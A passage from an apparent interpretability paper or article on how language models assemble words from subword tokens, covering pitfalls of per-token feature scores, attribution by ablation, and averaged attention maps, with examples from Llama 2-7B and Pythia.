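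But models also assemble words from token sequences they have almost never seen, such as fo|lder and many misspellings. Repeated exposure can explain why a model has learned "folder", but not how it recovers the word from unfamiliar pieces. And if frequency alone made a sequence a unit, "of the" should be a much stronger unit than "Neil Young", because it is more common. Comparing the two would be a useful test, since "Neil Young" has a meaning that its parts don't supply.

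The best-supported account is that units of several sizes coexist. At the last token of "ampicillin", the hidden state can contain information about the ending, the particular drug and the tokens that spell it, and later parts of the network can use whichever helps. This explains why a model paraphrases instead of failing completely when its token induction heads are removed, and why the ending matters more for naming a drug's type than for judging its use.

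This account could fit almost any result, so it is testable only when it predicts which unit a task depends on. For example, it predicts that disrupting the representation of a whole word should harm translation more than exact copying, and that disrupting access to the word's fragments should harm copying more than translation. The experiments on Llama 2-7B match these predictions, but those on Pythia match them only partly.

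### Interpreting a model one token at a time

Many methods for explaining a model's behaviour give each token its own score or its own list of features, which are properties detected in a hidden state. These can be misleading if the model combines tokens. The last token of "northeastern" is "astern", which refers to the back of a ship, but a feature for compass directions at that token describes the whole word. Its absence at the earlier tokens "n" and "ort" doesn't mean that the model failed to recognise the word, because the word was not yet complete.

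Averaging over tokens causes a related problem. If a feature has an activation of 1 at the last of a word's four fragments and 0 at the others, its average over the word is 0.25, while the same feature on a single-token word would average 1. A model could then appear to represent a concept more weakly in Odia than in English only because the tokenizer divides the Odia word into more pieces. Taking the highest value within each word would avoid this particular error.

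Attribution scores measure how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. A simple method removes one token at a time and records how far the probability of the answer falls. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 1 if it receives both fragments of a name and with probability 0 otherwise. Removing either fragment lowers the probability by 1, so the two scores add up to 2. Removing both together also lowers it by 1, which is the correct total for the name.

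But always grouping fragments into words would hide other effects. A single score for "dimicillin" would not show that the model's answer came from the ending. An investigator can check for this by replacing each part separately and then both together, as in the drug experiment. If replacing one part has nearly the same effect as replacing both, that part should be scored separately. If replacing either part alone has little effect, the word or name should be scored as a whole.

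Averaging attention maps over all heads can also be misleading. The average would combine heads that attend to "window" to copy the next token with heads that attend to "ane" to retrieve the meaning of "windowpane". The model would then appear to divide its attention between two fragments, when different heads are retrieving different information. Showing the two groups of heads separately would reveal this difference.
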